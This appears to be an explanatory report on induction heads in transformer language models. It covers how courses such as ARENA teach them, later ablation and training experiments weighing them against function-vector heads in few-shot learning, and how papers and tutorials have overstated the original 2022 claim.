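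**Reading the circuit from the weights.** Finally, the learner tries to explain the heads without running any text through the model. To check for copying, the learner multiplies the induction head's OV matrix by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. The result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how much attending to one token raises the score of another. If the head copies, a token should usually raise its own score more than any other token's. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would have 2.5 billion entries, so it is easier to store the smaller matrices and calculate a few rows at a time.

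The learner tests the matching with a similar table, using the term c·WMb from the worked example at the start. This term compares the current token c with the token b just before an earlier position. For each c, the learner checks whether the best-scoring b is the same token. Finally, the learner uses the first-layer head's weights to check that the head attends one position back.

These checks test how induction heads work, while the narrow claim covers only what they do. They come closest to the evidence in the 2021 paper and share its limits. They use a model with no MLPs, and they show that the weights can carry out induction but not that these heads do nothing else.

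### Why the example teaches well

Induction heads make a good first exercise partly for practical reasons. McDougall and O'Rourke chose to teach so much mechanistic interpretability because learners get quick feedback and can do research without much background knowledge or computing power. The field also has plenty of open problems, and they thought it conveyed many of the hardest parts of alignment research.

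Induction heads have most of these advantages. The models are small enough to run in a free online notebook, the stripe is easy to see, and the circuit splits into a few steps that a learner can program separately. McDougall looked for this kind of structure when writing exercises. After replicating a result, McDougall would list the ideas each piece of code depended on and try to write exercises that tested one idea at a time. McDougall left out causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores facts, partly because implementing it mostly meant following an exact procedure carefully.

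The exercise also has a known answer, so learners whose code misses the right head know they have made a mistake. ARENA's 2026 participants felt that the exercises on evaluating language models gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. The drawback of a known answer is that learners never have to decide whether the explanation is right, which is much of the work in a real investigation.

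Good teaching material also attracts people to the subject. McDougall and O'Rourke thought that mechanistic interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because of "the abundance of educational material from programs like ARENA". If so, some learners do the exercise because it is available and works well, regardless of how important the finding is.

### BlueDot and the universities

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, offers a version of ARENA's curriculum. The main resources in its *Unit 2* cover building transformers, then TransformerLens and induction heads. Everything else in the unit is optional, including exercises on function vectors, the other kind of mechanism that researchers have proposed to explain few-shot accuracy. A learner who follows only the main resources will therefore study induction heads but not function vectors.

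Other groups have reused ARENA's material. By September 2023, ML4Good, another bootcamp, had asked to use parts of it, and people hoping to start an interpretability program in Southeast Asia had contacted ARENA. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* describes a two-week course in summer 2025 in which participants built GPT-2 small and learned interpretability techniques, apparently using some of ARENA's content.

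University teachers have presented induction heads in different ways. At Northeastern University in October 2024, Demidov and Goswami prepared a class chapter on them, with a notebook in which students could try different texts and look for the heads. They recommended an illustrated walkthrough by McDougall for a deeper understanding. A month later, at Aalto University in Finland, Poncini (2024) devoted one of the three parts of a talk, *Transformer mechanistic interpretability*, to induction heads and named McDougall's ARENA tutorial as an inspiration. Zhong (2026), in *Lecture 3*, covers them in a statistics course on the science of large language models, alongside the question of how models generalize to data unlike their training data. Zhong writes in the slides that mechanistic interpretability gets harder as models grow but that many of its basic mechanisms remain relevant.

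Many courses start elsewhere, however. In a spring course at Northeastern University (2026), students begin with the logit lens, which reads a model's developing prediction from its middle layers. They reach circuits only in week 8, with readings on the name-picking circuit and automated methods of finding circuits. The schedule has no session on induction heads, though it assigns a paper on function vectors in week 5. MAIA's *Week 6*, from a course run by an MIT student group, concentrates on circuit tracing in recent models and on newer ways to find out what a model is thinking but not saying. It ends with an argument by Nanda that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be only one of several defences.

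### How many people learned this way

ARENA publishes the most detailed figures. Its classes are small, but the number of applicants has grown:

| Run | Dates | Applications | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARENA 5.0 | 2025 | about 330 | 28 |
| ARENA 6.0 | September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 |
| ARENA 7.0 | January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 |

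These four runs taught 110 people, and many more have used the material online. By September 2023, more than 2,800 people had visited the site that hosted the exercises, and a discussion group for people studying them had over 300 members. ARENA did not report how many of these people completed the induction-heads exercise.

Participants usually enjoy the interpretability week. It was the favourite part of the course for 15 of the 29 people in ARENA 7.0 and 9 of the 26 in ARENA 8.0. Average self-rated confidence at identifying circuits rose from 4.2 out of 10 before the course to 8.7 afterwards in ARENA 7.0, and from 4.3 to 7.9 in ARENA 8.0. These gains are large, but they don't measure whether participants could find an unfamiliar circuit. McDougall and O'Rourke already wanted better measures than self-reports in 2023.

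It is also hard to tell how many careers ARENA has changed. At the end of the eighth run, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of them had found the opportunity directly through being at ARENA.

These records show that several prominent courses teach induction heads early and that hundreds of people have had the chance to do the exercise, but not that most interpretability researchers started this way. According to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS drew more than 600 people, while ARENA teaches fewer than 30 at a time. Some of the other attendees probably learned from the same exercises online, but many came from fields such as NLP, where people were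 analyzing language models years before the exercise existed.

The closest thing to a survey of new researchers comes from MATS, a program that pairs them with experienced mentors. Nanda's 2023 group used ARENA's material extensively during training, and 6 of its 15 members rated it among the three resources that had helped them most. That is a good result given how many resources they had to choose from, but Nanda was training the group, and the members were rating ARENA's material as a whole rather than saying where they had started.

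## What have later experiments found about induction heads and in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues never removed induction heads from their large models, which would have been the most direct test of the broad claim. Other researchers have since done so in open models of similar size. Some found that few-shot accuracy fell sharply, others that it barely changed.

### Removing induction heads from large models

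Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They gave every head an induction score, then ablated the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average on a sample of English text and disturbs later layers less than setting the output to zero. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

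Many of the tasks were puzzles that the models could hardly have learned in training. In one, each example was a string of four letters with a label. Strings that repeated a pair of letters, such as "X H X H", had the label Foo, and random strings had the label Bar. The model then had to label a new string. Without any examples it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. These are Llama's accuracies with ten examples:

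| Task | Full model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs (fruit and animal, or furniture and profession) | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

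Removing about ten induction heads, 1% of all the heads in Llama, lowered its scores by up to 32 percentage points. Removing about 31 brought its scores on the letter puzzles close to chance. Removing 1% of the heads in InternLM2 lowered its scores less, by at most 18 points, but still far more than removing random heads did.

The word pairs are especially relevant to the broad claim, which requires induction heads to match things that are similar but not identical. Crosbie and Shutova never put a query such as "mango shark" after an example such as "mango monkey", so the model had to recognize a different fruit and a different animal, although it could still copy the label.

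To test whether the heads' attention pattern was responsible, they also left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama, this did nearly as much damage as removing the top 1% of heads, and in InternLM2 it often did more.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved models' accuracy on ordinary language tasks. Removing the top 1% of induction heads eliminated 63.8% of Llama's improvement at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%. Without those induction heads, the model did worse on a sentiment task with ten examples than with none. The main exception was a hate-speech task.

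These results are good causal evidence that heads with high induction scores matter for few-shot accuracy in large models. The results do not rule out other mechanisms, as Crosbie and Shutova acknowledged. They also do not show whether the heads matter because they perform induction or because some of them do something else as well.

### Function-vector heads

Hendel and colleagues in 2023 and Todd and colleagues in 2024 independently found another mechanism for few-shot learning. When a model reads a prompt full of antonyms, certain heads, called function-vector heads, produce an output that represents the task. Researchers can average that output over many such prompts to get a function vector. If they add this vector to the model while it reads a prompt with no antonyms, the model often answers with an antonym. An induction head needs something in the prompt to copy, whereas a function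 vector can help a model produce an answer that the prompt doesn't contain.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They calculated a function-vector score for each head in three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, each with ten worked examples, and average the head's output.
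2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so the prompt no longer shows how to do the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record how much more likely the correct answer becomes.

In symbols, the score is

score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

In a made-up case, the model has to give the opposite of "hot". After shuffled examples, it gives "cold" a probability of 0.04, and replacing one head's output raises this to 0.11, so the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged these scores over 100 prompts for each task, then over tasks.

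A head's function-vector score measures its effect on the model's answers, while its induction score measures only where it attends. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for improving few-shot answers, which gives those heads an advantage in any later test of few-shot accuracy. They reduced this advantage by using 26 tasks to choose the heads and 19 others to test them.

### Why excluding the overlap changes the result

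Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The lack of overlap means little in the smallest model, where the top 2% is a single head. In a model with 1,024 heads, a 15% overlap is about three heads out of 20.

Yet the heads' induction and function-vector scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing enough heads with high induction scores will therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

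Yin and Steinhardt first ignored this problem and removed between 1% and 20% of heads in order of score. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy most. Removing induction heads also hurt it more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. The effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads became more similar as more heads were removed, probably because the two groups then had more heads in common.

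If three of a model's 20 strongest induction heads also carry function vectors, and removing all 20 lowers accuracy by 15 points, we can't tell whether the other 17 mattered. A better test keeps those three and removes the other 17 plus the next three strongest induction heads. If accuracy then falls no further than it would after removing 20 random heads, most of the original loss came from the three heads that also carry function vectors.

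Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and removed function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads, a method they call ablation with exclusion. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still hurt it considerably, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

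This is strong evidence against the broad claim for few-shot accuracy. The function-vector score uses a head's average output over many prompts, so copying a different token each time would add little to a head's score, because averaging blurs the tokens together. Excluding the heads already known to improve few-shot answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest will look unimportant. A more serious limitation is that heads with high scores on both measures stay in place in both tests, so the experiment can't show which of their two abilities matters.

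The results were different for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap became less clear as the models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ablations, in which induction heads accounted for most of the token-loss difference in small models. The conflict may be due to the studies' different models and ablation methods.

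In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion on three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was a standard transformer with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying some of its own layers. The third had 28 different layers and ran one block of eight twice, so it applied 36 layers in total.

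In all three models, as Yin and Steinhardt had found, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy and induction heads for the token-loss difference. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one on both measures. The grown model had inherited many of its induction heads. The 12 strongest descended from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of them came from just two.

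The importance of induction heads therefore depends partly on how a model gets its depth, and also on the position in the text. With 9% of heads removed, losing induction heads did more damage later in the text. In the grown and looped models, this damage eventually exceeded the damage from losing function-vector heads, which did not happen in the standard model.

### Why the studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work pointed to induction heads. The most important, in their view, is that Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference rather than few-shot accuracy. Earlier ablations also ignored the correlation between the two kinds of head. Finally, much of the detailed work used small models, and in the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

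These reasons explain the difference from the 2022 study well. But Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters, so only the correlation can explain the difference from their results. Their top 1% of heads may have included several that also carried function vectors.

The tasks also differed. Crosbie and Shutova's puzzles used labels that appeared in the prompt, so the model could answer by selecting the right label and copying it. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks came from research on function vectors and required answers that the model could not copy from the prompt. Induction heads might matter a great deal for the first kind of task and very little for the second. Running ablations with exclusion on the Foo and Bar puzzles would be a good way to test this.

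In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), Yang, Cho and Inoue suggest another explanation for why removing induction heads lowers accuracy. They divide few-shot learning into recognizing the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and working out which label belongs to which input. Some heads push the model towards the whole set of labels, and others towards the correct one. Models without the first kind of head often stopped answering with a valid label, while those without the second chose among the labels roughly at random. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the first kind, so removing them might lower accuracy by making the model less likely to answer with a valid label.

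This could explain some of the ablation results, but probably not those on Crosbie and Shutova's puzzles. They took the most probable allowed label as the model's answer, even if another output was more probable. A model that had only lost track of the labels could still have given the correct one a higher probability. The fall to about 50% suggests that the model could no longer identify the correct label.

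*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that in three Pythia models, some function-vector heads write information that helps with the task, while others partly cancel it. An experiment that removes a mix of both could understate how much the helpful heads contribute.

### Do function-vector heads need induction heads first?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of the seven Pythia models, using eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

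One possible explanation is that induction is a simple mechanism that helps a model learn a better one. This fits the finding that induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training but not the reverse, though some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Another possibility is that function-vector heads combine induction with other functions, and their induction scores fall because they split their attention across these functions. If so, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them still greatly impaired in-context learning.

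Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads formed, so induction heads may have produced the early gains. Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still form.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar experiment by training a model with little incentive to copy. They call their method Hapax, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained two models of 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One trained normally. For the other, they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. In the text 7 K 2 9 7 K, for example, the second K does not count, because 7 had already been followed by K. The rule is

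leave out token j if the pair (token j − 1, token j) has already occurred

This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and made copying a bad strategy for the rest. When the current token has appeared before, any next token that still counts toward the loss must differ from every token that followed the current token earlier, so an induction head's prediction is always wrong.

By the end of training, the Hapax model was 66% less accurate than the normal model at continuing repeated random sequences, a test of copying. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and the Hapax model had no sudden phase change. Şahin and colleagues also trained a model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens left out at random. It continued the sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the normal model at that point,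 compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model. So the effect comes from which tokens were left out, rather than from having less training data.

They then gave both models 34 tasks that require a new answer. For instance, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model should produce "Cairo". In some tasks, the right answer can appear in an example by chance, so they also tested prompts where it never did.

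| Average accuracy with five examples | Normal model | Hapax model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Correct answer never appears in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The Hapax model did about as well as the comparison model on standard prompts. It did better on prompts where copying could not help, though both models began to improve on these at about the same stage of training. Function-vector heads still developed in the Hapax model and mattered for its answers. A model therefore does not need to develop the usual number of strong induction heads first, at least for these tasks and at this size. For few-shot tasks that need a new answer, this is better evidence against the broad claim than the ablations, because the model learned the tasks without relying heavily on copying.

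Hapax weakened copying without eliminating it, so a small amount of induction may have been enough to help. A stricter version also left out tokens that closely resembled an earlier continuation, and its copying accuracy was 89% lower than the normal model's. On standard prompts, it did worse than the normal model on 17 of the 24 tasks where they clearly differed, but it did better on 16 of 26 when the answer never appeared in the examples. Its training left out more than half of the tokens, so it may not have learned useful patterns unrelated to copying. All the models were fairly bad at these tasks. The main results come from one training run per model, although two extra runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

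Şahin and colleagues also measured the token-loss difference. It rose suddenly in the normal model and got worse during training in the Hapax model. At positions where copying could not predict the next token, the two models were about equal, and neither showed a sudden jump. The 2022 measure therefore mostly tracks copying. This makes the broad claim more plausible for the token-loss difference, but also less interesting, since heads that copy will naturally explain most of such a measure.

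### Why induction heads appear suddenly

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* explains why induction heads appear suddenly in a small artificial setting. Two-layer attention-only models were given two labelled images of handwritten characters, then had to label a third image showing one of the same two characters. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the models had to look back at the examples. At first they learned only that the answer was one of the two labels shown, and got it right half the time. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy jumped to almost 100%.

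The researchers looked for the cause of the jump by clamping parts of the circuit, making them work perfectly from the start of training while the rest learned as usual. They identified three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching, and its copying. With the other two clamped, each part improved smoothly. The jump came from learning all three at once, because each is of little use without the others. Multiplying three numbers has a similar effect. If each starts at 0.1, the product is 0.001, and doubling one of them raises it only to 0.002. When the other two have reached 1, the same doubling raises the product from 0.1 to 0.2.

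Clamping also showed why some data delays the jump. The models took longer to learn matching when the data had more kinds of character, and longer to learn copying when it had more labels. These results fit the usual account of the circuit, though only on a toy task.

The same experiments give a reason to distrust ablations of single heads. The strongest of the eight second-layer heads reached 98% accuracy on its own, yet removing it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other heads compensated. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by removing up to 20% of heads at once, though the remaining heads could still have compensated for some of those removed.

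*What Survives the Reset* (2026) tests how much an induction circuit helps a language model early in training. The researchers took a model partly trained on ordinary text and transplanted only its induction circuit into an untrained model. After 30 million words of further training, the new model had about 80% of the head start it would have got from the whole original. But ordinary training soon made up most of that head start. The fully pre-trained model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 45% lower than that of a model that started untrained after 10 million words of further training, and only 1% lower after 300 million.

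### Tests of copying

The narrow claim has held up better, though the evidence is sometimes noisy. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, studied serial recall, the task of repeating a list in its original order. Their prompts showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and then a new list for the model to copy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally went from one letter to the correct next one with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads reduced it to 0.90.

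In a second experiment, each model was given 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one from the middle. Five of the eight model versions tested were most likely to continue with the word that had followed the repeated word the first time, as expected from induction heads. Removing 100 induction heads greatly reduced this tendency. Llama hardly showed the tendency even before any heads were removed.

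Other results from the letter task were less clear. Removing 25 random heads from the base version of Llama did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads (0.46 against 0.54). Removing 100 random heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced the probability to zero, which made the comparison uninformative. Mistral and Gemma, the other two model families, never learned the task reliably.

Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.34 across all the heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more. The two groups almost certainly measured different things, so it is uncertain whether they removed the same kind of head.

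Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed only the strongest induction head from each of eight small models and tested how well they could still copy. This did significantly more damage than removing random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not significant, possibly because other induction heads took over.

Removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying measure fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. Because an MLP is much larger than a single head and later layers depend on its output for many purposes, this result doesn't show that MLPs do the copying. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits contribute to in-context learning, and doesn't claim that attention matters more than MLPs.

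*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives models a built-in component for copying. It reports that these models, with 1.7 billion parameters, copied random sequences better than standard ones but developed far fewer induction heads. On sequences of 128 tokens they had four, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models. Together with the Hapax result, this suggests that models develop many induction heads when copying is useful and nothing else does it for them.

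### From exact copying to estimating

Even in simple settings, an induction head can do more than copy what followed an exact match. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied small transformers trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next token depends only on the last few. An obvious way to predict the next token is to find every earlier place where the same few tokens occurred and count what came next, but exact matches are rare when the model has to match several tokens.

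Older language models, which worked by counting short sequences of words, dealt with this through smoothing. They gave some weight to shorter matches and some probability to continuations they had never seen. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer induction circuit can do much the same. Every earlier position votes for the token that stands there, and its vote counts for more if the tokens just before it match the most recent ones:

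P(m) = (c/V + total weight of the votes for m) / (c + total weight of all votes)

Here m is a possible next token, V is the vocabulary size, and c is a constant explained below. Each matching token multiplies a vote's weight by a learned factor.

Suppose that the vocabulary is just K, 2 and 9, that the model compares the last two tokens, and that each match triples a vote. This example leaves out c for now.

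| Earlier positions | Matching tokens | Token they vote for | Total weight | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | K | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 17% |

If each match multiplied a vote by 100 instead of 3, K would get about 98%, and the head would copy almost literally. The same circuit can therefore copy or make a more cautious estimate, depending on how heavily it weights full matches.

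The constant c comes from the special token that many models place at the start of a text. When a head gives some of its attention to that token, this adds a few votes, split equally among all possible next tokens. With c = 6 in the example, each token gets two extra votes, and K's probability falls to 46%. The start token therefore has a statistical use, as well as giving a head somewhere to attend when nothing matches.

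The attention patterns in the trained models matched these predictions, and in several settings the models predicted at least as well as the older counting methods. The theory also fits Redwood's finding that some induction heads compare more than one token. A partial match in a Markov chain still requires some identical tokens, however, and the broad claim needs a looser kind of matching, since translation requires a head to recognize that different words mean the same thing.

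## Do courses and papers state the finding more strongly than the evidence allows?

Olsson and colleagues put their main caveats in the abstract of the 2022 paper. They called their evidence that induction heads "might" account for most in-context learning "preliminary and indirect", and described the evidence for larger models as correlational. They also explained, in parentheses, that by in-context learning they meant that a model's loss falls as it gets further into a text.

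The rest of the paper varies in how strongly it states the claim. One main heading introduces arguments that induction heads "are the mechanism" for most in-context learning, without the qualifier "might". The introduction calls the case circumstantial, while a later passage calls it "relatively strong, though not conclusive". People who summarize the paper from different passages could easily disagree about how confident its authors were.

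### Seven reports of the finding

The table sorts seven texts from 2025 and 2026 by whether they state only the narrow claim, state the broad claim with caveats, state it without caveats, or apply it to few-shot learning, which the 2022 study did not measure. Two of the texts have not come up before. *Induction Heads* (Tsugrii, 2025), a chapter of a self-published online tutorial, teaches the circuit. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether induction heads matter in a model that handles speech as well as text.

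These examples are hand-picked, some for their striking wording, and do not come from a systematic search. They show how the claim can change, but the size of each group can't be used to estimate how common that kind of report is.

| Text | How it presents induction heads | Closest group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* | Copying heads whose emergence is reproducible | Narrow claim only |
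| Barez and colleagues | Copying heads that support in-context learning, with causal evidence from a small model | Narrow claim only, plus a limited role in in-context learning |
| Yin and Steinhardt | A hypothesis about the main mechanism of in-context learning | Broad claim with caveats |
| D'Angelo and colleagues | Circuits "believed to underlie" in-context learning | Broad claim with caveats, though only one word of them |
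| *Agentic Large Language Models* | A specific algorithm behind a complex capability | Broad claim without caveats, if the capability is in-context learning |
| Pouw and colleagues | The primary mechanism of in-context learning, in a study of few-shot prompts | Broad claim moved to few-shot learning |
| Tsugrii | The primary mechanism of few-shot learning | Broad claim moved to few-shot learning |

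### How the claim moves to few-shot learning

A writer can repeat the claim word for word and still change its meaning, because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues noted in their 2022 study that the few-shot meaning had received more attention, but they used the other one. D'Angelo and colleagues open their paper by defining in-context learning as adapting to new tasks from examples in the prompt, and they present induction heads as the standard circuit for it in language models. Both statements are conventional, but together they apply the 2022 claim to an ability that the study did not measure.

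Yin and Steinhardt recommended keeping "in-context learning" for the few-shot meaning and calling the other measure the token-loss difference. But in their introduction, they too cite the 2022 paper for the view that induction heads are the key mechanism of few-shot learning, shortly before explaining that the paper measured something else.

Tsugrii's tutorial says without hedging that induction heads are "the primary mechanism for few-shot learning in transformers" and that language models could not generalize from examples in a prompt without them. But Şahin and colleagues' Hapax model later generalized from such examples about as well as a normal model, even though it copied poorly.

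Some of the tutorial's examples don't fit its explanation. In one, the prompt pairs Paris with France and Berlin with Germany, and the model should complete Madrid with Spain. Tsugrii attributes this to finding a repeated token and retrieving what followed it, but "Spain" isn't in the prompt. In another, a cat chases a mouse, and the model should predict that a dog chases a bone. A head that copied what followed "chased the" last time would predict "mouse". These are good examples of few-shot learning, but literal copying can't fully explain them. The tutorial later mentions looser "fuzzy" matching but gives no evidence that it produces these answers.

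Tsugrii also presents Anthropic's training results as a rise in accuracy, from 22% at step 10,000 to 72% at step 15,000. Olsson and colleagues tracked loss, not accuracy. At about a million tokens per step, their small models would also have finished training before step 15,000. The figures may be illustrative, but a beginner would take them for measurements.

The tutorial appeared in January 2025, about a month before Yin and Steinhardt published their ablations, so it could not have considered them, but other researchers had already described function vectors. Tsugrii includes one useful qualification, that 2024 research suggested induction heads were a stepping stone to more sophisticated circuits.

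A learner can find at least one mistake in the tutorial by scoring all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The tutorial tells readers to look for induction heads in layer 2, but the clearest example in the TransformerLens notebook is in layer 5. An exercise of that size would not expose the mistake about few-shot learning.

### From an argument to a finding

Pouw and colleagues fairly describe the 2022 paper as arguing that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning. In the next sentence, they call this a "finding" that Crosbie and Shutova later corroborated. The 2022 study showed that induction heads appeared in training at the same time as a drop in loss. Crosbie and Shutova didn't repeat that result, but they made it more interesting by showing that removing the heads lowered few-shot accuracy.

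Their summary of possible mechanisms includes two other accounts of in-context learning. One treats it as a hidden form of gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a model, and the other as learning from prediction errors. The summary leaves out function-vector heads, the competing explanation most relevant to their experiment.

In that experiment, the model sees a written sentence followed by a recording of it, then another written sentence that it must speak. In the basic version, the two sentences share no words, so the model can't reuse the recording. One example improved its performance, and a second improved it further. Removing the top induction heads eliminated the ability.

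This is causal evidence from a kind of task that nobody had tested this way, but it may not distinguish induction heads from function-vector heads. The speech model is adapted from Llama 2 7B, one of the 12 models in which Yin and Steinhardt compared the two. In models of that size, removing induction heads did little damage to few-shot accuracy if the strongest function-vector heads were left in place. Reading a sentence aloud also means working through it word by word, so it may depend on something like copying more than most few-shot tasks do.

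*Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, correctly reports that the heads emerged at the same time as a sharp increase in in-context learning. In the next sentence, it calls this one of the first cases in which "a complex capability was traced to a specific, discrete algorithm". That is reasonable if the capability is continuing repeated text. But if it is in-context learning, as the previous sentence suggests, the textbook is treating a correlation in time as an explanation.

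The same chapter gives readers good reasons to be careful by distinguishing a suggested circuit from one that experiments have shown to be causal, and by recommending causal scrubbing as a way to get beyond "just-so stories". Researchers at Redwood had used that method to show how incomplete the standard account of induction heads was.

### Careful reports and understatements

The 2026 review of the field by Barez and colleagues describes the finding briefly but keeps the important distinctions. It attributes the causal evidence from ablation to an attention-only model and describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex. It also explains that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that point. Researchers have to intervene in training to show that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop, and for this the review cites the smeared-key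 experiment. Its overview of methods uses different colours for formally published work and work that has not been peer reviewed.

The review slightly understates the ablation evidence, because the 2022 study also removed heads from small models with MLPs. It overstates the smeared-key result by reporting that the change came earlier in "deeper models", when it did so only in the two-layer model. This error probably comes from the 2022 paper's main text.

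Yin and Steinhardt make a larger mistake by understating the evidence. In the February 2025 version of their paper, they write that the 2022 study covered "small attention-only models (1-3 layers)". The study included models with MLPs and up to 13 billion parameters, and even the ablations covered models with up to six layers.

The mistake matters because Yin and Steinhardt give model size as one reason the two papers' results differ, and that reason looks stronger if the earlier study never examined large models. The earlier study did examine them, but only for correlations. The mistake does not affect Yin and Steinhardt's own experiments.

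Inaccurate citations are common enough in other fields that finding some here would not be surprising. *MyCites*, a proposal for reporting them, describes a study in which Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology. The cited article did not support the statement at all in 7.2% of cases, and in another 11.1% the article was open to other interpretations, including the opposite one.

### How citation can strengthen a claim

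A misreport does more damage when other writers repeat it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this process through the medical literature on one claim. The claim was that muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Greenberg mapped the 675 citations among 242 papers that discussed the claim.

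Greenberg's analysis centred on ten papers with relevant experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this group, a pattern Greenberg called citation bias. Two of the six unfavourable papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so later authors were avoiding the results rather than the laboratory.

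Another process, amplification, makes a claim look better supported when people cite papers that contain no data on it. Suppose a review cites four experiments, and ten later papers cite the review. These 14 citations create 40 chains from a later paper to an experiment, although nobody has run a new experiment. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive chains increased 777-fold. Four reviews from one research group lay on 95% of the chains.

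Repetition also changed the claim. One group had proposed that the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited that proposal but stated as fact that the protein appears before other damage. Greenberg used the term "transmutation" for cases where citation alone turns a hypothesis into a fact, and "diversion" for cases where a writer cites real content but changes its meaning.

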